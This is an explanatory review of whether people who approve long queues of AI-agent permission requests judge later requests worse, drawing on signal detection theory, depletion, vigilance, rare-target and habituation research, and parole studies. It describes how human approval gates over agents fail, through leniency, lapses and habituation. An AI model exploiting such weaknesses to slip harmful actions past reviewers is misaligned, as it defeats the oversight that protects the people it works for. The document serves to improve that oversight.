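# Decision quality across long queues of batched approvals

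## What a decline in judgment along a queue would look like

A person who approves or rejects many requests in a row may judge the later ones less well than the earlier ones. Researchers have looked for such a decline in nurses, radiologists, factory inspectors and judges, and the best-known claim of one concerns parole rulings. A popular explanation is decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making decisions drains people and so makes their later decisions worse or simpler. The question also matters to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little oversight. Agents often need a person's permission to continue, and software can collect their requests and present them all at once.

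An agent working overnight on a company's servers might leave 200 requests for a person to review in the morning, such as deleting a folder, installing a package or sending a file to an outside address. In this example, four of the requests would do harm. Batched approvals are requests that software holds and shows to a person together, to approve or reject in one sitting. A request's queue position is the number of decisions the reviewer has made before it in that sitting. Prevalence is the share of the queue that is harmful, here 2%. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops (doctors call this sensitivity), and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly stops. A reviewer who stops three of the four harmful requests and 20 of the 196 harmless ones has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 10%.

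If the catch rate falls between the start of the queue and the end, the reviewer's judgment may have worn down, but the fall can also have other causes.

### Discrimination and threshold

The standard tool for separating them is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection among the theory's later uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check the outputs of AI systems.

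In this theory, every request arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but a routine cleanup script can look alarming and a data leak can look like a backup. Suspicion therefore follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound requests and one for harmful requests, with the harmful curve centered at a higher level of suspicion. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discrimination, written d′. At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can't tell sound requests from harmful ones.

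The reviewer also needs a rule for when to say no. The theory represents it as a threshold c, a point on the suspicion scale above which the reviewer stops the request. Measure c from the midpoint between the two peaks, so that the harmful curve has its peak at +d′/2 and the sound curve at −d′/2. The two rates are then the parts of each curve that lie above c:

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

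Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, so Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Anyone who knows the catch rate and the false alarm rate can calculate d′ and c. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is minus the average of those two z values. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) uses the same model for a memory test in which people sort words they have studied from new ones.

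Psychologists call a positive c "conservative" because the observer is slow to report a signal. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses these measures to study when language models act, follows that convention. The term is misleading for approvals, because a reviewer with a high c needs a lot of suspicion before stopping a request and is therefore lenient.

Suppose the reviewer starts the morning with d′ = 2 and c = 0. The table compares two ways their decisions could get worse by the end of the queue. For simplicity, it applies each state to all 200 requests and gives averages.

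| State of the reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful stopped (of 4) | Sound stopped (of 196) | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 3.4 | 31 | 83% |
| More lenient | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 4 | 97% |
| Worse at telling items apart | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 2.0 | 31 | 83% |

The catch rate falls from 84% to 50% in both cases, but only the reviewer whose d′ has dropped to 1 has become worse at telling harmful requests from sound ones. The lenient reviewer has just become more reluctant to reject requests.

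The remedies differ too. If a reminder to be stricter moves the lenient reviewer back to c = 0, the catch rate returns to 84%, with 31 sound requests stopped, as before. For the reviewer with d′ = 1, the same reminder restores the 84% catch rate only if it moves the threshold to −0.5, which also stops half of all sound requests, 98 of them. Stanislaw and Todorov make the same point about quality-control inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. They write that the usual cause is a change in threshold, and that the remedies developed for it would fail if discrimination had declined instead.

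A more lenient threshold isn't always a mistake. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a framework in which the best threshold depends on how common the targets are, how much harm each kind of error does and how closely the targets resemble everything else. In the example, moving c from 0 to 1 lets through about 1.4 more harmful requests and spares about 27 sound ones. That is a good trade only if a harmful request does less than roughly 20 times the damage of a needless stop. (The general formula for equally wide curves is c = ln[(1 − p)/p × harm of a false alarm/harm of a miss]/d′, where p is the prevalence. At 2% prevalence and d′ = 2, the best threshold is 0 when a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm.) The drop in d′ makes decisions worse however the two errors are weighed, because that reviewer misses more harmful requests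 and stops just as many sound ones.

### Why the approval rate says so little

The share of requests approved is close to useless as a measure of decision quality, though it is the easiest figure to get from an approval log. With four harmful requests in 200, the lenient reviewer's approval rate rises from about 83% to 97%, even though their ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones hasn't changed. The reviewer whose judgment has worsened still approves about 83%. Their approval rate rises by less than one percentage point, while the number of harmful requests they approve rises from 0.6 to 2.

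A high approval rate is also hard to interpret by itself. A perfect reviewer of this queue would approve 98%. Among reviewers who approve 97%, one with d′ = 4 and c = 0.3 catches 96% of the harmful requests, the lenient reviewer in the table catches half, and one who rejects requests at random catches 3%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they are reading the prompts.

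Percent correct is no better a measure. Stanislaw and Todorov include it among the measures that mix discrimination with threshold. It is also misleading at low prevalence, because the move to leniency raises it from 84% to 97%, and a reviewer who approves everything unread scores 98%.

The catch rate at least measures performance on harmful requests, which is presumably what the company cares about. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals as people spend longer watching for them, has relied on this one number and so can't show what has declined. They add that when false alarms are very rare, as they can be in approval queues, even having both rates may not help. A reviewer with d′ = 4 and c = 1 catches 84% of harmful requests and stops about one sound request in 740. If the catch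 rate falls to 50% because the reviewer has become more lenient, c has risen to 2 and false alarms have practically vanished. If it falls to 50% because discrimination has worsened, d′ has fallen to 3, c has risen to 1.5, and the false alarm rate is unchanged. In a queue with 196 sound requests, the expected number of false alarms is 0.006 in the first case and 0.26 in the second, so an observer will most likely see none in either case.

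A reviewer who stops reading some requests can look like one whose judgment has changed. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that not attending at all reduces both catches and false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower discrimination. For example, suppose the reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 approves 40% of the requests unread and judges the rest exactly as before. The catch rate is then 50% and the false alarm rate is just under 10%. The formulas give d′ = 1.3 and c = 0.65 for those rates, even though neither value changed for the requests the reviewer read.

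The bell curves are also an assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov consider their equal widths particularly doubtful, and if the widths differ, d′ changes whenever the threshold does. Graded answers, such as ratings of each request from 1 to 6 for suspicion, can reveal unequal widths, but yes-or-no answers can't. A modest drop in d′ computed from yes-or-no decisions is therefore weaker evidence of lost discrimination than it looks.

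### Queue position and the clock

Someone who starts on the queue at nine in the morning and spends 30 seconds on each request finishes the 150th at 10:15. The number of decisions made, time on task, time of day and time awake all advance together along the queue, and any of them could affect judgment. The right response depends on which one is responsible. Smaller batches should help if the cause is the number of decisions, but if it is the time of day, the reviewer could do the same batch at a better time.

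Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where morning and afternoon shifts overlap for a few hours. During the overlap, nurses from both shifts take calls from the same pool of patients. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls on average, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for the afternoon nurses. Comparing the two groups controls for time of day. It can't separate the number of calls from the hours at work, because the morning nurses had more of both, and it can't account for time awake, because the call records don't show when the nurses got up.

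Studies of long queues often use position to stand in for time. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) use the number of mammograms an expert has read since the last break as a proxy for time on task. This is reasonable, but their experts read faster as they went along, so a hundred late cases took less time than a hundred early ones.

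### What a convincing test needs

The order of the queue must be unrelated to the cases in it. An agent's requests are far from meeting this condition if they appear in the order the agent made them. A typical job begins with reading files and installing tools and ends with deploying, overwriting and deleting, so the later requests are riskier, and a reviewer who rejects more of them may still be judging well. An experiment can solve this by shuffling the requests, or by having two people go through the same queue in opposite directions. If performance changes with position in both directions, the cases can't be the reason. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could use the second method because the trial that produced their data had assigned half of the mammogram sessions to be read that way. On the Swedish advice line, the system assigned calls to nurses in a practically random order as they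 came in.

Computing a catch rate also requires a known right answer for each item. For the mammograms, the answers came from biopsies and from cancers found within three years of screening. The nurses' urgency ratings have no known right answers, so Andersson and colleagues could test whether ratings changed with fatigue but not whether they became less accurate.

Even with right answers, four harmful requests are too few to learn much from. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 84% will catch all four only half the time, and about one time in eight will catch two or fewer. A perfect score also makes d′ impossible to compute, because z of 100% is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of harmful items, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes d′ computable but adds no information. A study would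 need about 26 harmful requests in each half of the queue to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in catch rate from 84% to 50% between the first half and the second, by the usual standard of statistical significance. At four a night, that would take 13 nights, and a smaller decline would take far longer to establish.

Finally, the researchers must choose their measure before they see the data. Andersson and colleagues consider the failure to do this the main problem with the literature on decision fatigue. Earlier papers had used decision fatigue to explain more antibiotic prescriptions, more opioid prescriptions, fewer recommendations for surgery and higher urgency ratings. Each result makes sense in hindsight, but a hypothesis that can explain both more treatment and less is hard to refute. An analyst studying an approval log would have just as much freedom. They could look at approvals,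 rejections, seconds per request or questions sent back to the agent, split the queue at position 50 or 100, and call almost any trend fatigue.

A journal accepted Andersson and colleagues' plan before they had access to the new data. In it, they specified two outcomes, the direction in which fatigue should shift each, and the exact rules for which calls to include. They also looked at how long calls lasted, and labelled that analysis exploratory from the start. They did not predict a direction for it, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions or take longer over each one.

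## Laboratory experiments on depletion, vigilance, rare targets and habituation

Psychologists have studied four main reasons why a reviewer might judge the hundredth request less well than the first. Self-control might run down with use, attention might drift during a long watch, people might search less carefully for things they hardly ever find, or they might stop responding to a prompt they have seen many times. In a laboratory, researchers can decide at random who does the tiring work and can plant targets with known right answers, which they can't do with an approval log. But hardly any of these experiments involve judging anything like a request from an AI agent.

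### Depletion

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store that takes time to refill. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues introduced the theory in *Ego depletion* (1998). In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat near fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who had to eat the radishes and leave the cookies alone later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten the chocolate kept trying for about 19. Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues extended the theory to decisions in *Making choices impairs subsequent self-control* (2008). After making a long series of choices between products, people took a hand out of ice-cold water sooner than people who had considered the products without choosing.

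If this is right, a reviewer at request 100 has less self-control left and is more likely to take the easiest option. The theory doesn't specify which option is easiest, but in an approval queue it is presumably approving, because rejecting a request often means explaining why and waiting for the agent to try something else.

*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the design that most later experiments follow. Half the participants start with a task that demands self-control and half with an easier version, and then everyone does the same second task. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) cite their earlier average of the published experiments, d = 0.62. Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory. At d =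 0.62, a random person from the group with the easier first task would outperform a random person from the other group about 67% of the time.

Published experiments on depletion overstate the average effect if null results go unpublished. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, cites a range of −0.10 to 0.25 for the effect after correction for this bias. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, which also reviews the doubts about selective publication, looked for depletion in data from Many Labs 3, a large joint project, and did not find it.

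*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) was the first large test of depletion with a plan fixed in advance. Across 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, the effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At d = 0.04, a randomly chosen rested participant would outperform a randomly chosen depleted one 51% of the time, rising to 54% at the top of the interval.

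Baumeister and Vohs objected to the first task. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button for every word containing an "e". In the depleting version, they pressed only if the "e" wasn't next to another vowel. Baumeister and Vohs argued that self-control means overriding an impulse, and that these participants had never built up an impulse to press for every "e". Englert and Bertrams find the objection reasonable. They report that Baumeister and Vohs had suggested other tasks, which the project's leaders turned down because they wanted computerized tasks that worked across languages and cultures. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* expresses doubt that anyone would have questioned the task after a positive result.

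*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) largely answered the objection. Specialists in depletion proposed the tasks, and the 36 participating laboratories chose between two procedures. In one, participants first crossed out every "e" on a page, to build the habit. Half of them then switched to a harder rule, and afterward everyone worked on puzzles, some of which were unsolvable. In the other, participants wrote a story with or without restrictions on which letters they could use, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

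Among the 3,531 participants, the effect was d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of an effect around 0.30. That analysis excluded 30% of the participants, under rules that Vohs and colleagues had set in advance. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and significant, and the data no longer favored either hypothesis. Englert and Bertrams object that the estimation questions don't measure self-control, and that 15 minutes of crossing out letters may have bored the control group enough to deplete it too. These are fair points about a null result, but the people who chose the tasks were not hostile to the theory.

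*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) is the one positive result on this scale. Participants did the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells another color, and then a task that required them to look away from a sudden flash. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, the effect was d = 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding those who may have answered at random. Some pairs of tasks may therefore produce a small effect, but one far below 0.62.

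*Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, calls the effect's replicability "well established" and recommends longer and stronger first tasks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the multi-laboratory results. The recommendation deserves more attention, because a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs 50 minutes to reach request 100, much longer than most depleting tasks last. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (2015), Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih used 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work, while the control group watched relaxing videos. Fatigue made people's choices less stable, but these were economic choices about uncertain gains and losses, where a change of preference isn't an error.

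The 2024 review also describes a change in the theory, which now holds that people with little willpower left are conserving it rather than that they have run out. This change brings the theory close to its main rival.

### Effort as a cost

The rival view is that tired people can still think hard but are less willing to. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews experiments in which people gave up money, and even chose physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions of a memory task. Rewards can offset this reluctance, and people work harder when more depends on the answer.

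Psychologists disagree about why people find mental effort aversive. One possible reason is opportunity cost, since a mind busy with one task can't do another. *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement* describes a model by Kurzban and colleagues in which the expected benefit of full attention falls as people gain experience with a task, and they feel the growing relative opportunity cost as fatigue. Otto and colleagues discuss another account, in which effort depends on how far a person has to move from their prior beliefs. On that account, approving would take little effort for anyone who expects nearly every request to be sound.

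A small brain-imaging study supports the general idea. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Feeling Mental Exhaustion?* (2025) describes how 28 volunteers did tiring memory tests in a scanner and chose between easier tests and harder ones that paid more. The researchers' summary in *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* reports that fatigue made people more likely to pass up larger rewards that required more effort. They tried harder only when the pay was high. Vikram Chib, whose laboratory ran the study, suggests that people may feel more tired than their brains are.

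Economists have a precise version of this theory, called rational inattention. A person decides how much information to gather by weighing its benefit for the decision against the effort of getting it. Andersson and colleagues used the theory to derive their predictions for the Swedish nurses. They modeled fatigue as an increase in that effort, so a tired person gathers less information and relies more on what they already expected.

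The example of 200 overnight requests shows how this could work. Suppose that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, that approving a harmful request does 20, and that 2% of requests are harmful. Let λ be the cost of one unit of information, on the same scale of harm. In the standard form of the theory, which measures information by Shannon entropy, the best policy gives these rates:

catch rate = q / [q + (1 − q)e^(−20/λ)]

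false alarm rate = q / [q + (1 − q)e^(1/λ)]

q is the share of all requests that the reviewer stops, so it equals 2% of the catch rate plus 98% of the false alarm rate. When λ is near zero, information takes almost no effort to acquire, so the catch rate approaches 100% and the false alarm rate approaches zero. As λ rises, the two rates move toward each other because the reviewer knows less about each request.

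| Cost of information (λ) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 85% | 8% | 2.5 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 8 | 52% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 92% |
| 10 | 31% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 100% |

Doubling the cost of information from 5 to 10 cuts the catch rate by almost two-thirds but barely changes the approval rate, because discrimination falls and the threshold rises. Above about 13, looking is no longer worthwhile, so the reviewer approves everything without reading it.

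The real decline is probably gentler. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and had them choose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but people often didn't. They paid more attention when a right answer was worth more, and in the experiment that varied the payoff, 81% of them behaved in a way consistent with some cost of attention. But they usually responded to the payoff less strongly than the Shannon version predicts. In the formulas above, doubling λ has the same effect as halving all the stakes, so people who respond weakly to stakes should also respond weakly to fatigue, if fatigue works by raising λ. Dean and Neligh didn't tire anyone, so their experiments can't show whether it does.

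They also found that people were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, which the Shannon version doesn't allow for. This suggests that a reviewer who is saving effort would miss subtle harms before blatant ones.

### Vigilance

In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, so Norman Mackworth built a test, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. At 30 seconds per request, a reviewer gets through 60 in half an hour, so if approvals followed the same curve, most of the drop in detection would occur well before request 100.

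Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

The decrement is largest when events come quickly and when observers have to compare each event with one they remember, rather than with something in front of them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues divide the explanations into overload, in which watching is hard work that wears attention down, and underload, in which the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Overload fits the effects of speed and memory. The phone call fits underload better, because answering a telephone provides little rest.

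Two recent reaction-time experiments also point toward boredom or lost motivation. PsyPost's *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* reports that when experimenters set people increasingly hard goals, from 450 milliseconds down to 350, their responses didn't slow over the session and their minds wandered less. They were 45 milliseconds faster on average than people with a fixed goal. But the fixed-goal group came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the experiments tested reaction speed rather than detection of rare signals.

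An older dispute concerns what declines during a long watch. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory applied signal detection theory to long watches and concluded that observers became more reluctant to report a signal but could still tell signals from noise. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a version of the clock task and found a clear loss of d′, the measure of how well observers tell signals from noise. Klein and Feltmate point out that detections hadn't fallen in the Broadbent and Gregory experiment, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain. But Broadbent and Gregory got the same result two years later, and a review in the 1970s listed more than ten further studies without a loss of d′. Most of the evidence for a loss came from the clock task.

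Some early results don't fit one proposed reconciliation, that discrimination declines when events come quickly and only the threshold moves when they come slowly. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of discrimination with a response every 5 seconds, but Broadbent and Gregory found none in their second study, with a flash every 3.5 seconds. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed a row of disks every 2 seconds and also found no loss of d′.

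A third possibility is that observers stop looking from time to time. Researchers can distinguish this from the other two possibilities by varying how obvious the signal is and plotting the share that observers detect at each level. A change in threshold shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of discrimination makes it less steep. Lapses in looking lower the top of the curve, because observers then miss even the most obvious signals. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the first study of this kind found all three changes. Later studies confirmed the lapses and the change in threshold, but not the loss of discrimination.

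*Using Signal Detection Theory to Better Understand Cognitive Fatigue* links fatigue to both lower sensitivity and a more conservative threshold, but it relates performance to self-reported tiredness, not to time spent watching. On balance, the evidence is stronger for a more conservative threshold and more lapses than for lower sensitivity.

Lapses may be the most worrying of the three for approvals, because a reviewer who has stopped reading will approve even a request to delete the production database, which a more lenient reviewer who still reads everything would stop.

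An approval queue also gives people longer to notice a problem than Mackworth's clock did. The pointer's double jump lasted a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it for good. A request stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can reread it, though they may not.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even early in a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. Participants looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

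People may miss some rare targets because they get into a rhythm of pressing "no" and notice the target just too late. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) by letting participants take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses associated with rarity disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with harder, X-ray-like images in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), and participants still missed rare targets more often. An undo button would therefore let people correct some rushed approvals, but probably not many where the dangerous part is on line 40 of a script.

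Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a two-part explanation in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010). When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note in their mammogram study that neither change requires a loss of d′. In an approval queue, the higher threshold would lead a reviewer to approve a suspicious upload because earlier uploads had always been fine. A reviewer who stopped searching early would read the first few lines of a command and approve it without checking the rest.

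This behavior is partly reasonable. Take the reviewer with d′ = 2 from the earlier example, and suppose that a miss and a needless stop do equal harm. If half the requests are harmful, the best threshold is c = 0, with a catch rate of 84%. At 2% prevalence, the best threshold is c = 1.95, and the catch rate falls to 17%. A reviewer who wanted only to minimize mistakes would therefore let most of the harmful requests through. But one leaked database usually does far more harm than one needless stop, and people find it hard to adjust for that. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways of getting participants to adopt a better threshold. Most failed, but inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback worked.

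Prevalence is a property of the whole queue, so by itself it doesn't predict worse decisions on request 100 than on request 1. A difference can arise because new reviewers have to learn how rare harmful requests are. With four in a shuffled queue of 200, there is about an even chance that the first 30 contain none. As a new reviewer sees more harmless requests, their threshold for rejecting a request is likely to rise and then level off. Someone who has reviewed the same agent for months already knows that harmful requests are rare and is likely to be lenient from the first request.

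Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with the disks links this to the vigilance decrement. They varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. Catches and false alarms were both less common when targets were rarer. The threshold for reporting a target also rose over the session, especially when targets were rare. So at 2% prevalence, a reviewer would start out lenient and become more lenient over the session.

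### Habituation

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. A person who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. Unlike fatigue, habituation is specific to the thing that repeats, so a new sound still gets the person's full attention.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested for habituation by showing people computer security warnings in an MRI scanner. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions. It fell much less for warnings that changed their appearance each time. This is good evidence against tiredness as the explanation, since tiredness should have affected both kinds of warning. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because people may need less brain activity to recognize a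 familiar picture but still take its message just as seriously.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, is the better guide to behavior. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive workdays. Attention to the warnings fell within each day, recovered partly overnight, and declined over the week. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

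This explains why rest does not necessarily cure habituation. A break lets a tired person recover, but a habituated person has learned that nothing bad has ever followed this prompt, and rest doesn't make them forget it. Some of the response does return with time away, but in animal experiments it then fades faster with each new series of repetitions. A fully rested reviewer could be skimming again by the tenth prompt.

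Queue position is therefore a poor measure of habituation. A better one is the total number of similar prompts the reviewer has ever seen. On a reviewer's first day, request 100 should get much less attention than request 1. After a month of nightly queues, the two might get about equally little attention, so a study that found no decline across the queue would be falsely reassuring. The field experiment also can't separate a loss of discrimination from a change in threshold. People who heed fewer warnings may have stopped reading them, or may have read them and decided that the apps were probably fine.

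### How one decision affects the next

A decision can also depend on the request just before it. After a request to wipe a disk, a request to delete one folder looks mild. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (2014), Bhargava and Fisman found that people at speed-dating events were less keen on a partner they met right after a very attractive one.

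Reviewers may also avoid long runs of the same answer. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue analyzed decisions by Indian loan officers, among others, in *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016). The officers judged real past applications in random order, and they were less likely to approve an application if they had just approved the previous one. Chen and colleagues think the officers underestimated how often streaks occur by chance. The tendency to alternate was stronger after longer streaks, and weaker among experienced people and when incentives for accuracy were stronger.

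Both effects move the threshold up and down over the queue, and neither predicts a steady decline from request 1 to request 100. A queue in which 98% of requests are sound consists almost entirely of long runs of approvals, so a reviewer who distrusts streaks would occasionally stop a sound request because a bad one seemed due.

### Request 1 and request 100

The predictions below are for a shuffled queue and a reviewer new to the job.

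| Explanation | Request 100 compared with request 1 | Expected change in d′ and c | What a break should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion | More likely to get whichever answer is easiest | Not specified | Restore performance |
| Effort as a cost | Less reading, more reliance on expectations | d′ falls, c rises | Help if it makes effort feel cheaper; higher stakes should help too |
| Vigilance decrement | More misses, with most of the decline in the first half hour | c rises and some requests go unread; loss of d′ disputed | Restore much of the loss |
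| Rare targets | More misses once the reviewer has learned that harm is rare | c rises, with less time per request | Little, because harm is still rare |
| Habituation | Less attention to the prompt | Unclear, because skimming can look like a change in either | Restore part of the response, for a while |
| Previous decisions | No steady trend | c moves up and down | Weaken the influence of the last request |

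Most of these predictions come from experiments on people with little training and nothing at stake. The average participant in the 36-laboratory depletion study was 21 years old, and giving up on a puzzle harmed nobody. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues similarly object that participants in vigilance research know they are in a study, so missing a target carries none of the danger of missing a cancer. There is also evidence from medical imaging that people perform differently in experiments than in the clinic. The breast-screening experts whom Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied showed no vigilance decrement.

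Training could also change how hard the work feels. Otto and colleagues note that mental effort feels taxing when people have to control their thinking deliberately, and much less so when a process runs automatically. An expert radiologist can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal, so an expert who cuts the search short loses less than a student would. It isn't clear that a software engineer has any comparable instinct for an agent's requests, which can involve a tool or system the engineer has never seen.

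Short experiments may also make trained reviewers look better than they are. A participant who sees 40 warnings in an afternoon has had little time to learn to ignore them, while someone who approves 200 requests a night sees 50,000 in 250 nights.

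## Parole rulings and other court decisions

Judges are trained and their rulings have real consequences, so court records avoid the main weaknesses of the laboratory experiments. Some judges also work through something like a batch of approvals, deciding dozens of short cases a day with a yes or no.

The best-known study of such a queue, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight judges in Israel made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the rulings were on parole, and the rest were on other requests, such as moving to another prison or removing a tracking device.

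A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end.

The lowest points on that curve are based on few rulings, because sessions averaged only about 8 cases before the snack and about 11 before lunch. Comparing the first three and last three cases of each session is more informative. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison terms, judges granted 52% to 63% of the early requests and 9% to 27% of the late ones, depending on how long the prisoner had served.

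Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated rulings wore the judges down, so they increasingly chose the easiest answer, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since unfavorable rulings took an average of 5.21 minutes and had written verdicts averaging 47 words, compared with 7.37 minutes and 90 words for favorable ones. In an approval queue, where approving is probably easier, the same process would make a reviewer more lenient.

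Prisoners at the end of a session might have had weaker cases, so Danziger and colleagues ran regressions that controlled for the judge's usual leniency, the severity of the crime, months served, earlier prison terms, rehabilitation plan, sex and ethnicity. A case's position in the session still predicted the ruling. Judges who had granted a larger share of requests so far that day were more likely to grant the next one, the opposite of what a daily quota of favorable rulings would produce. When the regression included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases was significant. But the two had a correlation of 0.72, so this is weak evidence that deciding is more tiring than sitting in court.

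The finding depends on whether the order of cases was arbitrary, and Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think it was. Judges chose when to take a break, but a clerk gave them the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so they couldn't choose a break based on what the next case was. The order depended mainly on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. Attorneys waited in a room from which they couldn't see the hearings, and left by a different door, so they had little chance to learn that going first after lunch helped. Neither the attorneys nor the board members surveyed knew of the pattern. The recorded characteristics of the prisoners also showed no significant trend within sessions.

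### Which prisoners came last

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this account the same year in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Lawyers with several clients could also choose which case to present first, and might have started with the strongest.

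Legal representation can't explain the whole decline. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, those success rates would produce a fall from 35% to 15%, or 20 percentage points, while the original curve falls by about 60.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for representation, and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to affect the result. Their answer about prisons was weaker, because they knew which prison each prisoner came from for only five of the 50 days. Glöckner also points out that they didn't report whether the trend was as steep as before. A trend could lose half its size and still be statistically significant, so the reply doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the order of the prisoners.

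### Long cases near the end of a session

Glöckner raised a different problem, which would arise even if cases came in random order. Favorable rulings take longer, so fewer of them fit into the last minutes before a break.

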